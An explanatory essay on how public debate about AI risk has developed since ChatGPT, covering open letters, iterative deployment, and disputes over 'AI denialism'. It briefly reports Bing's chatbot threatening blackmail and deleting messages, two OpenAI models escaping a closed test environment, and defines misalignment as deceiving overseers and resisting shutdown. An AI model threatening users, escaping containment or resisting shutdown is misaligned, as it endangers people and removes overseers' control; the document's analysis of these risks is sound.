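# Public debate about AI risk since ChatGPT, and whether it has become more reasonable

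## How AI risk became a public subject, 2022 to 2026

Public debate about AI risk is the argument in news, social media, politics and surveys over what harm artificial intelligence could do and how to respond. The possible harms range from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. Before late 2022, the debate took place mainly among researchers and on a few specialist internet forums, with an occasional famous outsider such as the physicist Stephen Hawking joining in. Four years later, US senators talk about extinction, AI companies and their critics pay for campaigns against each other, and the technology has more than a billion users.

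Most of the debate concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text until it can produce language itself. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its predictions a little better. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training data.

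OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Little in it was technically new. The model came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and the company had already used much the same methods on an earlier system, InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate and then ranked alternative answers by quality. OpenAI trained a second model on the rankings to score answers, and used the scores to tune the first.

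ChatGPT was new in that the general public could easily try it. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companies had usually presented a new model in a technical paper or given programmers access through a software interface. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a web page with a text box, free to anyone with an OpenAI account, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI called the launch a step in its "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adjust to each before the next. It also warned users that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense or followed harmful instructions.

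Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied reactions to ChatGPT in its first two months, using 3.8 million tweets about it by 1.6 million users in 117 countries. The tone grew more critical, mostly because the people who joined later were more sceptical, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Programmers and mathematicians tended to join early and view ChatGPT favourably, while people who write for a living tended to join later and like it less. A change in the tone of the debate may therefore reflect new participants rather than a change in opinion.

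OpenAI announced on 31 July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported, and in September it reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT. These figures are not exact counts of people. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, researchers at the company acknowledged in 2025 that their method counted logins and browser cookies, so someone with two accounts or devices could appear twice. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of US adults said in February that they ever use ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Google's Gemini and 6% for Anthropic's Claude.

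### Two public warnings in 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded it writing "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" and then deleting its messages. *TIME* ran the story. *The Overton Window widens*, a forum post from March 2023, listed that story with pieces on AI dangers from the *New York Times*, CNN, NBC and Vox, and reported that most of the examples took about an hour to find. OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, that month.

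The first of the year's two big warnings followed within weeks, in an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. If the labs did not do so quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors checking that labs followed them. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and legal liability for harm caused by AI. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that the letter did not ask labs to stop AI research in general or withdraw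 products already on sale.

Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures on the open letter on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, calls the signatories "more than 30,000 experts". This overstates their expertise, since the letter's web page invites any reader to sign.

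The letter combined fears of propaganda, job automation, and machine minds that might replace humanity. Its footnotes cited both Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru's paper on the dangers of language models and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The reception was also mixed. A VentureBeat reporter found the debate louder and "even harder to decipher" the week Italy banned ChatGPT. A *Los Angeles Times* article suggested that executives who profess fear of their own product are marketing it. Rich Harang, a security specialist at the chipmaker Nvidia, told people to spend time on risks that already exist.

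On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the second warning, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of three leading AI companies among the signers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about the danger.

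The one-sentence statement signed in May did not commit anyone to a particular measure, which helps explain how company heads could sign it while their companies went on building AI. The organisers kept it short deliberately. They wrote in a preamble, reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the sentence should "open up discussion". Discussion did open up. Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review*, in a passage that OODA Loop reproduces, complained of whiplash because the talk had gone in six months from chatbots writing sea shanties to human extinction.

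### The quieter years, 2024 and 2025

The warnings then lost influence. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left the company, and Leike complained publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) described this as a defeat for the "doomers", the usual and mostly hostile name for people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity. Accelerationists, who think AI's benefits are so large that slowing it down would be wrong, now had the industry's money and set its direction. Axios' explanation was that extinction looked more far-fetched as the public got used to the limits of the tools it had. On that account, wide use made people calmer, but it may not have made them better informed. Axios added that the dangers AI ethicists had warned about, such as falsehood and discrimination,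 had grown in the same eighteen months, while the ethicists had also lost influence.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who regards the extinction warnings as a panic, wrote in *2024* (Techdirt, 2024) that the panic had peaked and then fallen. She cited Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In June 2025, a writer in The Japan Times said the accelerationists were "largely drowning out the doomers" and the public was very confused. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (a system about as capable as people across most mental work) "effectively proven wrong", the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

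People worried about AI's dangers kept speaking out. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That year the Future of Life Institute also began collecting signatures, 134,015 so far, for a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. But the makers of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast recall that most people had moved on and were using AI to plan birthday parties.

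### The return of the subject in 2026

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Future of Life Institute had paid for 30 online projects about AI safety, while political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump were attacking the "doomers". In July, after two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment in the Hugging Face incident, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would then outrun human control. Their request was narrower than the one in March 2023. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, but left open whether anyone should use them. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and, this time, Meta AI.

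The subject reached a mass audience in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. In the post, which TheWrap quoted, he wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

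*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier ones and shows that its arguments were not new. Leike's post, from 2024, had 6.1 million views. One by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril", had about a million in its first two days. Lichtenberg attributes the greater reach of Coxon's post to an audience already angry about data centers and electricity prices. He also draws on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described how a claim can come to seem plausible, whether or not it is true, because people keep hearing it. The hundred million views of Coxon's post are therefore not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

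Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause development. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down (Zhou, 2026, *U.S. "AI Doomsday*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed talk of AI wiping out humanity as nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) objected from the opposite direction that apocalyptic talk draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while executives grow rich. A wave of attacks on the people issuing warnings followed. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argued that industry insiders were amplifying the attacks, but granted that many groups on the warning side are also well funded.

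### Four things people mean by AI risk

Lennard and Coxon were largely talking about different things, as people have been in much of the dispute since 2023. It helps to distinguish four terms.

- **Present harms** are those that AI systems already do in ordinary use. An example is software that screens job applicants and repeats the prejudices in its training data.
- **Misuse** means that a person deliberately does harm with a system that works as designed, for instance a terrorist who gets help with a biological weapon.
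- **Misalignment** means that a system pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. Bing's threats to Lazar were a small and harmless case. A grave one would be a system that deceives its overseers and resists shutdown.
- **Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, as when people lose control of a superintelligence and never regain it.

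The last term describes how bad an outcome is, whatever its cause, so either misuse or misalignment could produce such an outcome. Evidence about one kind of harm also doesn't settle much about another. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That is good evidence about loss of control today, but it leaves open what later systems could do, or what a criminal could do with a current one.

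### Worry, salience and samples

Arguments about public opinion rely heavily on polls, and how well polls support them depends partly on the difference between worry and salience. Salience is how important people rank an issue against other issues. A voter may tell an interviewer that AI frightens her but still choose a candidate for his position on rents, because AI has low salience for her.

The other distinction is how pollsters find respondents. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from the population, for example by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. Each adult then has a known chance of selection, which lets the pollster calculate a margin of error. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, usually online and often for small payments. Pollsters weight the panel's answers to match the population on traits such as age and education, but weighting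 corrects only for traits they have measured. The remaining differences could matter in polls about AI, since people who fill in web surveys for money may well use chatbots more than other people do.

### The question and three answers

Has public debate about AI risk become more or less reasonable since LLMs came into general use, and did their wide release cause the change?

One view is that the debate has improved, because people who have used a chatbot and watched it fail can argue about particular systems and remedies, when before they had only films to go on. Another is that wide release made the debate worse, because it led people unimpressed by a free chatbot to deny the risk, led others to exaggerate it, and started a fight in which money and party loyalty count for more than evidence. A third is that the tone of the debate matters less than people on either side think, because worry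 about AI has spread widely but has barely changed how people vote, what laws legislatures pass or how fast the companies build.

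## The case that wide release improved the debate

People who think ChatGPT improved the debate argue that nobody reasons well about a technology they have never used. The free chatbot let anyone see a machine draft a competent letter and then invent a source, and people began to discuss failures like this instead of imagined machines. Supporters of this view say the public can then argue about real problems and governments can start writing rules. They also say that because early systems can do only limited damage, a bad rule or a missed danger does little harm and there is time to correct it.

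OpenAI made this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its statement on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The company wrote that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems" and put regulation in place. Society can then work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which makes it very difficult to plan without real-world experience. It preferred to release a system, watch what happened and make corrections. But it said it would significantly change its plans if releases began to do too much harm, for instance by helping criminals or speeding up an unsafe race.

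Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the strategy three years later, arguing that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it, and that this takes time. But he no longer mentioned low stakes. His examples were models that could make it easier to create a new pathogen, and others so skilled at hacking that defenders must hurry to secure important software. He said that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and he expected periods in which companies and governments would have to solve serious safety problems before going further.

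The view also had supporters who were far more worried than OpenAI. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Andrew Critch (2023) put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20%. He had spent about twelve years working to reduce existential risk and had signed the open letter calling for a pause. He still judged that OpenAI had reduced the danger on balance, mainly because it released products in "a sufficiently helpful-yet-fallible form" for society to hold a "less-abstract more-concrete public discourse". A chatbot had to be helpful for many people to keep using it, and fallible to give them something to worry about. Critch did not credit every company that released a chatbot, and he thought Microsoft so reckless that regulators should probably ban it from deploying AI models at scale.

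One reader who replied to Critch called ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to the discussion of existential risk since Yudkowsky's early essays. The reader said it had moved AI in people's minds from "pure science fiction" to "actually a thing", and that its faults had shown everyone how hard it is to make an AI system behave as its makers intend.

### Christiano on underestimating AI

Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, gave a different reason to think that holding back useful AI can backfire. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model on people's rankings of its answers and which OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. Critics said this work had hastened the arrival of dangerous systems by making AI more useful and profitable.

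Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, replied that avoiding RLHF would at best have created an "overhang", a gap between what AI systems can do and what people think they can do. He argued that people would "implicitly underestimate the capabilities of AI systems for longer", so progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Spending could jump too, because companies that spend little on training can multiply their budgets suddenly in a way that companies already spending heavily cannot. Christiano also believed that most useful safety work would come when researchers had systems close enough to dangerous to show the relevant faults. He thought these effects cancelled most, but not all, of the benefit of going slowly.

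This is a defence of a research method, and Christiano was cooler about the release of ChatGPT itself. In the discussion under his post he agreed that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models. But he expected that gap to close sooner or later anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, and he granted that one could reasonably call the release "a really destructive decision". GPT-4 followed about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If Christiano was right, ChatGPT woke the public up only that much sooner, which is a much smaller achievement than the one Critch credits to OpenAI. (Whether the debate would have changed without ChatGPT is a question about causes, and needs evidence of its own.)

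### The fire alarm that was not supposed to come

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, published five years before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event would alert people to AI risk in the way ChatGPT's admirers say its release did. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People in the groups were trying to look calm while checking whether anyone else was alarmed.

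A fire alarm breaks this deadlock, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. It works by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that worked like a fire alarm, because someone can always explain away an impressive result. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people mostly learned that chess takes less general intelligence than they had supposed. He expected serious people to keep disagreeing until somebody built AGI.

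He also doubted that a shock would do much good. He argued that a fright does not make a society reason well if it has made many mistakes at once about a danger, and that most of the people who could respond sensibly to a warning sign have already thought about the problem.

In 2023 some forum writers decided that he had been wrong. One wrote that there had been a fire alarm after all, since AI risk had become mainstream to a degree that would have been hard to predict in 2017. The reader who praised ChatGPT under Critch's post similarly argued that people used to expect the public to take the risk seriously only when it was too late for laws to help, yet there were already serious calls for regulation.

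One of Yudkowsky's predictions held up poorly. He had written that any general panic would start with a Hollywood film and focus on fairly trivial dangers. The alarm of 2023 started with working AI systems, and its best-known document was about extinction. But his main claim has survived. ChatGPT made it much less embarrassing for a scientist or a company head to say that AI might kill everyone, yet it did not produce agreement that the danger was real or that it was time to act. The warnings lost influence in 2024, and when they came back in 2026, politicians and company heads still disagreed about whether to take them seriously.

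Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, suggested before ChatGPT that an argument of this kind may be enough. Grace (2021) doubted that people usually wait for an alarm, even in real fires. In her account, they leave because evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. This account fits the years since 2022 better than the idea of a fire alarm does, and it is consistent with ChatGPT having helped. Grace conceded that the process was not obviously up to the challenge.

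### Whether frightening chatbots open minds

Other supporters of this view put more weight on fear than on familiarity. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum essay that followed the Bing chatbot's threats to users, argued that reckless releases had an upside because they got through to people who had dismissed the danger, and it looked forward to the next public scare. It cited Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of LLMs, who said on a podcast that he had become more concerned. It also cited Russ Roberts, host of the economics podcast *EconTalk*, who had been highly sceptical but seemed "pretty much won over" after interviewing the writer Erik Hoel.

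Two podcasts are thin evidence, and the essay's author admitted to making no systematic review. The example of Marcus also supports a slightly different conclusion, that the releases taught him something about the companies. He still doubted that LLMs were really intelligent, and according to the essay, he worried most about how OpenAI and Microsoft had rushed their products out and pushed Google into doing the same. The author also warned that advocates could easily waste a scare by sounding too certain or treating their audience as idiots. In the American climate debate, the author noted, half the public grew more sceptical even as the evidence and expert opinion converged.

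One reader of Critch's post asked another, who had praised ChatGPT, whether Microsoft deserved more thanks than OpenAI if bad behaviour is so instructive, since its chatbot behaved worse. The second reader replied that people could blame Bing's threats on a botched product, whereas OpenAI looked like a serious company that was trying hard and still failing, which is more worrying. People also used ChatGPT regularly, and regular use shapes intuitions more than a few headlines do. This is a plausible explanation of why ordinary failures might teach people more than spectacular ones, but the second reader had not yet tried it on anyone outside the field.

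Another reply to Critch raised a difficulty for iterative deployment. ChatGPT, Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 appeared within four months of each other, and the writer suspected that this rapid succession alarmed people. If the same progress had come slowly, the public might have got used to each step without noticing how far things had moved. OpenAI defends iterative deployment because small steps give society time to adjust. But small steps are also easy to ignore, and the debate may have started partly because progress was sudden, which iterative deployment is meant to avoid.

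### From capability to consequence

Nestor Maslej thought that the conversation about AI had matured by 2024. He manages the AI Index, Stanford University's annual collection of statistics about AI. In *From Capability to Consequence*, he wrote that people in 2022 and early 2023 mostly discussed what the technology could do, such as GPT-4's results in law school admission tests. Since then, they had become more interested in how society should respond. New models no longer gripped the public as before. Maslej attributed this partly to their modest improvements and partly to a new understanding that AI had arrived and that its effects would depend on what people chose to do about it.

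His best evidence is the speed of the political response. Policymakers arguably took a decade to react seriously to social media, but they took major action on AI within a year of ChatGPT's release. US agencies issued 25 AI-related regulations in 2023, and members of Congress proposed more than 180 bills. The European Union passed its AI Act.

ChatGPT's release was not the only cause of this. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the release. The number of bills also measures only how much attention legislatures pay to AI, which can be high even when they don't understand it. Studies of news and forum text can test whether the debate has shifted as Maslej describes, from what AI can do to what to do about it, but he did not cite any.

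### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's account of its own history supports its view of release, but one person who lived through that history disputes the account. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company withheld the full model for fear of misuse and gave some news outlets a limited demonstration. It then released a partial version, and months later the full one. Many academic researchers thought the fears were overblown or disingenuous, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

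In March 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the episode as a case of "outsized caution". The company explained that it had treated a weak system as practice for a dangerous one because it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. It now expected steady progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and it argued that under those conditions "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

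Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had been closely involved in deciding how to release GPT-2. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that he called this account a rewriting of history. Brundage wrote that the release of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, that many security experts had thanked it, and that none of this depended on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He worried mainly about how OpenAI might use the revised story. If people conclude from GPT-2 that caution was silly, he argued, anyone who wants to delay a release will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping".

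OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, came to much the same conclusion as Brundage. GPT-2's critics had wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, when nobody knew what people would do with it. Releasing it in steps let the company find out while it could still turn the model off. Mowshowitz broadly supported iterative deployment for current systems, but only if the company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop".

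Altman returned to the subject in *Our principles*, writing that the fear about GPT-2 was "a misplaced worry" but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. This gives Brundage part of what he asked for, because it treats GPT-2 as the origin of the strategy and no longer as its opposite, but it repeats the judgement he objected to, that the worry was misplaced. Brundage seems right about the history. GPT-2 did prove harmless, but OpenAI learned that by releasing it carefully, so the good result doesn't show that the care was a mistake.

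### Profit, money and rivals

OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a strong commercial interest in the argument that releasing them makes the world safer. The Decoder wrote that learning about safety from products in use "aligns well with their commercial strategy". The forum essay had cited Marcus's growing concern as a benefit of release, but Marcus told Nolan that iterative deployment was "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without proper testing. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called it "reckless experimenting on the public".

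The argument may be good even though it is convenient for OpenAI, and Critch, who did not work for the company, found it convincing. OpenAI's interest matters most when someone has to decide whether releases have become too dangerous. In 2023 the company promised to change its plans if that happened, but it makes the decision itself and loses money by stopping. Altman showed Nate Soares a draft of *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, and Soares told him that the promise was too vague to understand. According to Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, the published version added only that the plans were those "around continuous deployment".

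ChatGPT also brought in money and competitors. Mowshowitz saw it mainly as a "starting gun" for interest in LLMs and spending on them, and it turned OpenAI into a product company. If the release hastened the arrival of dangerous systems, it left the public less time for the better debate it had made possible. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's post, Christiano guessed that without the release, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. A critic there guessed eight to sixteen weeks, and worried more about Microsoft and Google racing each other. A reader of Critch's post blamed OpenAI for a loss of three to seven years, but was counting all its work since GPT-2. All three said their estimates were rough guesses.

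They differ partly because the writers disagree about what limits AI progress. If the price of computing power sets the pace, AGI arrives on the same date whatever OpenAI does, and early products give society more to look at beforehand. If new ideas set the pace, each successful product shows rivals what works and brings the date closer. The reader who estimated three to seven years thought the world was nearer to the second case. Another reader asked whether public concern was possible without the hype and funding, since the hype was a large part of what made people worry. If it was not, supporters of release have to accept the race along with the concern.

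### What people learn from weak systems

Low stakes limit the harm from early mistakes, but they may also make the lessons less useful. Soares told Altman that releasing weak systems would not help with problems that humanity has only one chance to get right. A chatbot that invents a source does little lasting harm and can be improved by its maker, but if a system took control away from people, nobody could apply the lesson. Altman wrote in his draft that gradual release would "avoid" situations with only one chance, and in the published text that it will "minimize" them. Soares also pointed out that researchers can learn a great deal by studying the inner workings of systems they already have.

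Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs only slightly from the last. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would meet that condition. A writer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, found a tension in OpenAI's forecasts: the company calls progress continuous, but it also expects AI to start changing the world within a few years, eventually by more than it has changed since the 1500s. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* adds that OpenAI had admitted its current safety methods would not work on superintelligence, because they depend on people being able to supervise the system.

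In a 2025 statement, OpenAI described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and said it might restrict riskier systems to trusted users. Some lessons probably still apply to later models. A person who has seen a chatbot ignore its maker's instructions knows that companies don't fully control what they build, and that will matter more as the systems get stronger.

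The public may also have drawn a less useful lesson. Three years after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observed that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search", and that the gap between how most people used AI and what it could do was "immense". This is the overhang that Christiano described, and wide release had not closed it. Yudkowsky had similarly noticed in 2017 that experts who headed AI laboratories and wrote that AGI was decades away often cited their daily experience of how stupid their systems were. They were right about those systems, but that experience was a poor guide to the next few years.

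## The case that the debate became less reasonable

Two groups of writers think the debate about AI has got worse since 2022. One complains that educated people refuse to see what AI can do, and the other that science fiction and company publicity make AI look far more powerful, and so more dangerous, than it is. Both complaints can be true, since different people can make opposite mistakes.

### AI denial

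In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk complains that respected news outlets keep publishing what he calls "AI denialism". Some articles portray chatbots as incompetent, some insist that they only match patterns, however impressive the results, and others say that AI will have little effect on the economy. His most striking example is an essay in *The New Yorker* by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" and admitted that she had never used ChatGPT.

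Mounk's argument about incompetence is strong, because anyone can test it by giving a chatbot a text to translate or a program to write. His argument about the economy is weaker. He conceded that AI had not yet disrupted most office work or brought the promised gains in productivity. He plausibly explained that firms and regulated professions such as medicine need time to reorganise around a new technology. But it is wrong to accuse a journalist of "denial" for reporting that the gains haven't arrived, since the journalist agrees with Mounk about the facts and differs only about the future.

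The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, compared AI denial on the left with climate denial on the right. He says climate sceptics first claimed that the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, and later that action would cost too much. He sees AI's critics retreating in the same way, saying first that it was only autocomplete, then that it would never reason, then that no serious business used it, and then that the whole industry was a financial bubble.

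Bregman's main evidence comes from METR, a research group that estimates the length of coding tasks AI can complete on its own, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The figure rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. He concluded that "AI capabilities are doubling every 3 months". This overstates the evidence, because his yearly figures up to 2025 imply a doubling about every four months, and they cover only coding. Even so, a rise from seconds to hours in four years is hard to reconcile with the idea that the technology was about to stall.

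Bregman also disputed a statistic popular with sceptics, a widely shared MIT study's supposed finding that 95% of companies' AI pilots brought no measurable return. According to Bregman, the 95% includes the 80% of companies that never ran a pilot. So out of every 100 companies, 20 tried and about 5 succeeded within six months. A success rate of one in four is modest for a technology with AI's reputation, but it is five times the reported rate.

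### The argument from next-word prediction

In *The left is missing out on AI*, an essay for the AI newsletter Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans focused on the argument that an LLM only predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. He thinks left-wing writers use this argument to end the discussion. He quoted the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow, who called AI "just a word guessing program", and found much the same claim in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*. People who accept the argument treat the question of what AI can do, now or later, as settled. They reason that a program that guesses words can't think, so nobody needs to prepare for it.

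Kagan-Kans replied that the description is roughly true but the conclusion doesn't follow. Carbon dioxide warms the planet even though it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, because of how its molecules absorb heat. Next-word prediction can likewise involve more than its simple description suggests. To continue a physics solution or a legal argument correctly, across millions of cases, a system probably has to build some internal representation of what the text is about. Developers now also train models on people's preferences and on working through problems step by step.

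Mounk also thinks that an LLM, which plays chess using patterns from past games, comes closer to Garry Kasparov's intuition than IBM's Deep Blue did. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by calculating enormous numbers of possible moves. A programmer who commented on the essay rejected the comparison, writing that people learn little by repetition beyond the alphabet and the times tables, and that the likeness between brains and current AI is "an invention of the AI community".

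The academic version of the next-word argument is narrower than the popular one. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and three co-authors popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without knowing what the words refer to. Bender has argued that training on text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", because text contains only the form of language. This theory of meaning doesn't predict which tasks a system will fail at, so no test result can refute it, and someone who accepts it can still expect an LLM to take their job.

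Kagan-Kans complains that people who repeat the slogan treat it as a forecast about AI's abilities, and such forecasts have done badly. In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that AI's improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall", but three markedly stronger models came out within weeks.

### The critics' answer

Bender (2026) had objected to the label in January in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, after Louis Rosenberg, the head of an AI company, used it in an essay. She wrote that it makes opponents of AI look frightened, ill-informed or wishful, when they are rejecting the industry's terms for the discussion. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* to direct attention to the harm companies do in making and selling these systems. She pointed to people who fight data centers, organise workers or help students see through marketing, and said that none of them had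 opted out of the conversation.

Richard Stevens of the Discovery Institute, an organisation best known for promoting intelligent design, shares little of Bender's politics but made a similar objection. He wrote in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* that denialism means rejecting established facts, and that Rosenberg had not named one person who did so. He called the accusation "poisoning the well", because it turns readers against critics without answering them.

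This charge applies less to Kagan-Kans, who names and quotes his opponents. But his comparison with climate denial, like Bregman's, is unfair in one respect. Climate deniers rejected measurements of past warming, whereas much of the argument about AI is about what it will do next, and a doubter may be wrong about that without denying any evidence.

The technology journalist Brian Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed out that polls routinely find Americans more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions often succeed in stopping data centers, and that laws to restrain AI have won majority support in states such as New York, Colorado and California. Audiences cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly to keep executives from using AI against them. Merchant credited much of this to left-liberal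 criticism, but said AI executives had helped by announcing that they meant to automate everyone's job. He suspected that people accuse the left of ignorance to change the subject.

The activist Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, called Merchant's answer persuasive but still mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. Merchant shows that the public shares many of the left's worries, but Kagan-Kans asks whether left-wing intellectuals describe the technology correctly, which doesn't depend on how popular their worries are. The left is also divided. Kagan-Kans praised Senator Sanders for taking AI's dangers seriously, while Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, mocked him for it.

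On jobs, the critics have a better case than Kagan-Kans allowed. A manager can replace a competent person with a cheaper, worse machine, so it isn't absurd, as he thought, to claim both that bosses will replace workers with AI and that AI can't do the work. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss how employers use new technology as leverage to deskill workers and make their jobs less secure, which doesn't require the technology to be good. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, believes that LLMs will keep getting better, but in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) he also expects companies to have strong reasons to use machines "even if humans would do the job better", because machines don't tire or ask for raises.

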